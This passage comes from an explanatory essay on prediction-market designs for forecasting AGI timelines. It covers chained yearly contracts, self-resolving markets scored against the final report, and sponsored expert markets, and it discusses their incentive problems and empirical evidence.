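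Copying last year's answer might also be a good strategy. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI will be compared with earlier technologies, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their previous forecast. But the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, so there was still a change to predict.

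If a market priced how many panelists will choose a scenario, readers could also easily mistake that price for the scenario's probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) identified this problem in LEAP's question about "rapid progress".

### Markets that pay the next year's price

An exchange could price "AGI before 2037" with a chain of contracts, one for each year. At the end of 2027, the 2027 contract pays the market price of the 2028 contract, which a year later pays the price of the 2029 contract, and so on. Only the last contract pays $1 if AGI arrives before 2037 and nothing otherwise. Traders therefore get a payout every year.

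Chaining contracts solves less of the problem than it seems to, because each contract only keeps the price close to next year's price, and only the last one ties it to AGI. If interest is 4% and everyone puts the probability of AGI at 50%, the first contract in a ten-year chain can trade anywhere from 34 to 66 cents, the same range as an ordinary ten-year contract. If everyone expects next year's price to be 50 cents, this year's has to be between 48 and 52. But if they expect 64, this year's can be anywhere from 62 to 65, and nobody can profit by correcting it, even though nobody thinks AGI is that likely.

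A trader who believes the probability is 40% when the price is 20 cents earns nothing if next year's price is also 20 cents, even if the trader is right. To match the return on a savings account, the trader needs the price to rise to at least 20.8 cents. That requires only a small correction by other traders, who must close 4% of the gap between 20 and 40 cents within the year. If other traders learn gradually, the chain gives the trader a guaranteed exit, whereas the owner of an ordinary contract has to find a buyer.

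Fashions can spread through the chain in the same way. Someone who thinks the probability is 10%, but expects a popular book about AI to push next year's price to 30 cents, would buy at 20 cents to profit from the rise. Their purchase raises this year's price before the book comes out. A trader who owns many of this year's contracts could also push up next year's price just before the payout, unless the exchange bases the payout on the average price over several weeks.

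The exchange could pay $1 as soon as AGI arrives, so that every contract depends partly on the event itself. But if the chance of AGI in a given year is 5%, the payout would still depend on other people's opinions 95% of the time.

### Markets that settle themselves

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a market that can be settled without anyone knowing whether the event happened. Traders arrive one at a time, see the earlier reports and state a probability. After each report, the market has a small fixed chance of ending. The last report then takes the place of the outcome, much as another panel's forecast does in reciprocal scoring.

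If a trader changes the forecast from p to q and the last report is r, the trader's score is

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose a trader raises the forecast from 30% to 45%, and the score pays $100 a point. The trader gains $14.68 if the last report is 60% and loses $4.72 if it is 30%.

A trader could try to influence the last report instead of predicting it. Two confident reports that roughly agree can score better than two unsure ones that agree exactly, so a trader gains by pushing later people towards 0% or 100%. To prevent this, the market pays the last k traders a flat fee and scores only the earlier ones. At least k people then add their own evidence after each scored trader, which weakens that trader's influence on the last report.

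How large k must be depends on how good the evidence is. If each trader has one private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, a formula from Srinivasan and colleagues shows that 45 later clues are enough to keep the last report a trader expects within one percentage point of the trader's own belief. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149, and at 55% it takes 461. Clues about the date of AGI are probably weak. With k at 149 and an average of 199 participants, each person would have only a 47% chance of being scored.

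With a large enough k, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof needs five assumptions:

- Traders are perfectly rational, care only about their average profit, and know this about each other.
- They all start from the same probabilities before seeing any private evidence.
- Different evidence always leads to different beliefs, so people can work out a trader's evidence from their report.
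- Once the true answer is fixed, one trader's evidence doesn't help to predict another's.
- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and nobody's is close to conclusive.

The second and fourth assumptions are unrealistic for AGI. Kokotajlo and SDM gave 39% and 5% chances of AGI before 2030 on a forum where they could read the same arguments, so they probably started from different assumptions. AI researchers also share much of their evidence because they read the same papers. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets also need the fourth assumption to guarantee honesty.

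Honest reporting is only one of the possible equilibria. Everyone could instead repeat the same number, which would earn them a score of zero, or everyone could swap the meanings of Yes and No. The researchers consider both less plausible than honest reporting, but they say the design needs an empirical test most of all.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical about markets that settle on their own prices, and calls them a bubble with no fundamental value. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so the market's accuracy doesn't show how they would behave if they expected to be paid on prices.

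### Paying experts to trade with each other

A sponsor could instead keep ordinary contracts and choose the traders. It might invite 40 experts, give each $500 to trade with, and let them keep whatever they have when the market settles. That would cost at most $20,000, plus a market maker's subsidy of up to $4,331 for a market covering every year to 2100 with b = 1,000. The experts would risk none of their own money, start with equal amounts, and always have a price to trade at. They would still have to wait for AGI to collect their money, so the sponsor would do better to fund markets on indicators that settle within a year.

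Evidence from small markets is mildly encouraging. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company, and found that the markets' forecasts had up to 25% less squared error than those of the companies' own experts, although Google's traders were too optimistic about Google. Asterisk describes the trials at companies and intelligence agencies as small, with mixed success. It also cites a study in which a prediction market forecast the 2024 Atlantic hurricane season more accurately than other methods, though that is only one season.

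Keeping traders interested is hard even inside a company. Google filled its 2005 market with entertaining questions to attract them, and did the same with its current market, built in 2020. An AI company could use an internal market to collect forecasts from staff who can't trade in public, and they could use confidential information without leaking it. But the company would probably keep the prices secret, and its staff might be as optimistic about their own models as Google's traders were about Google.
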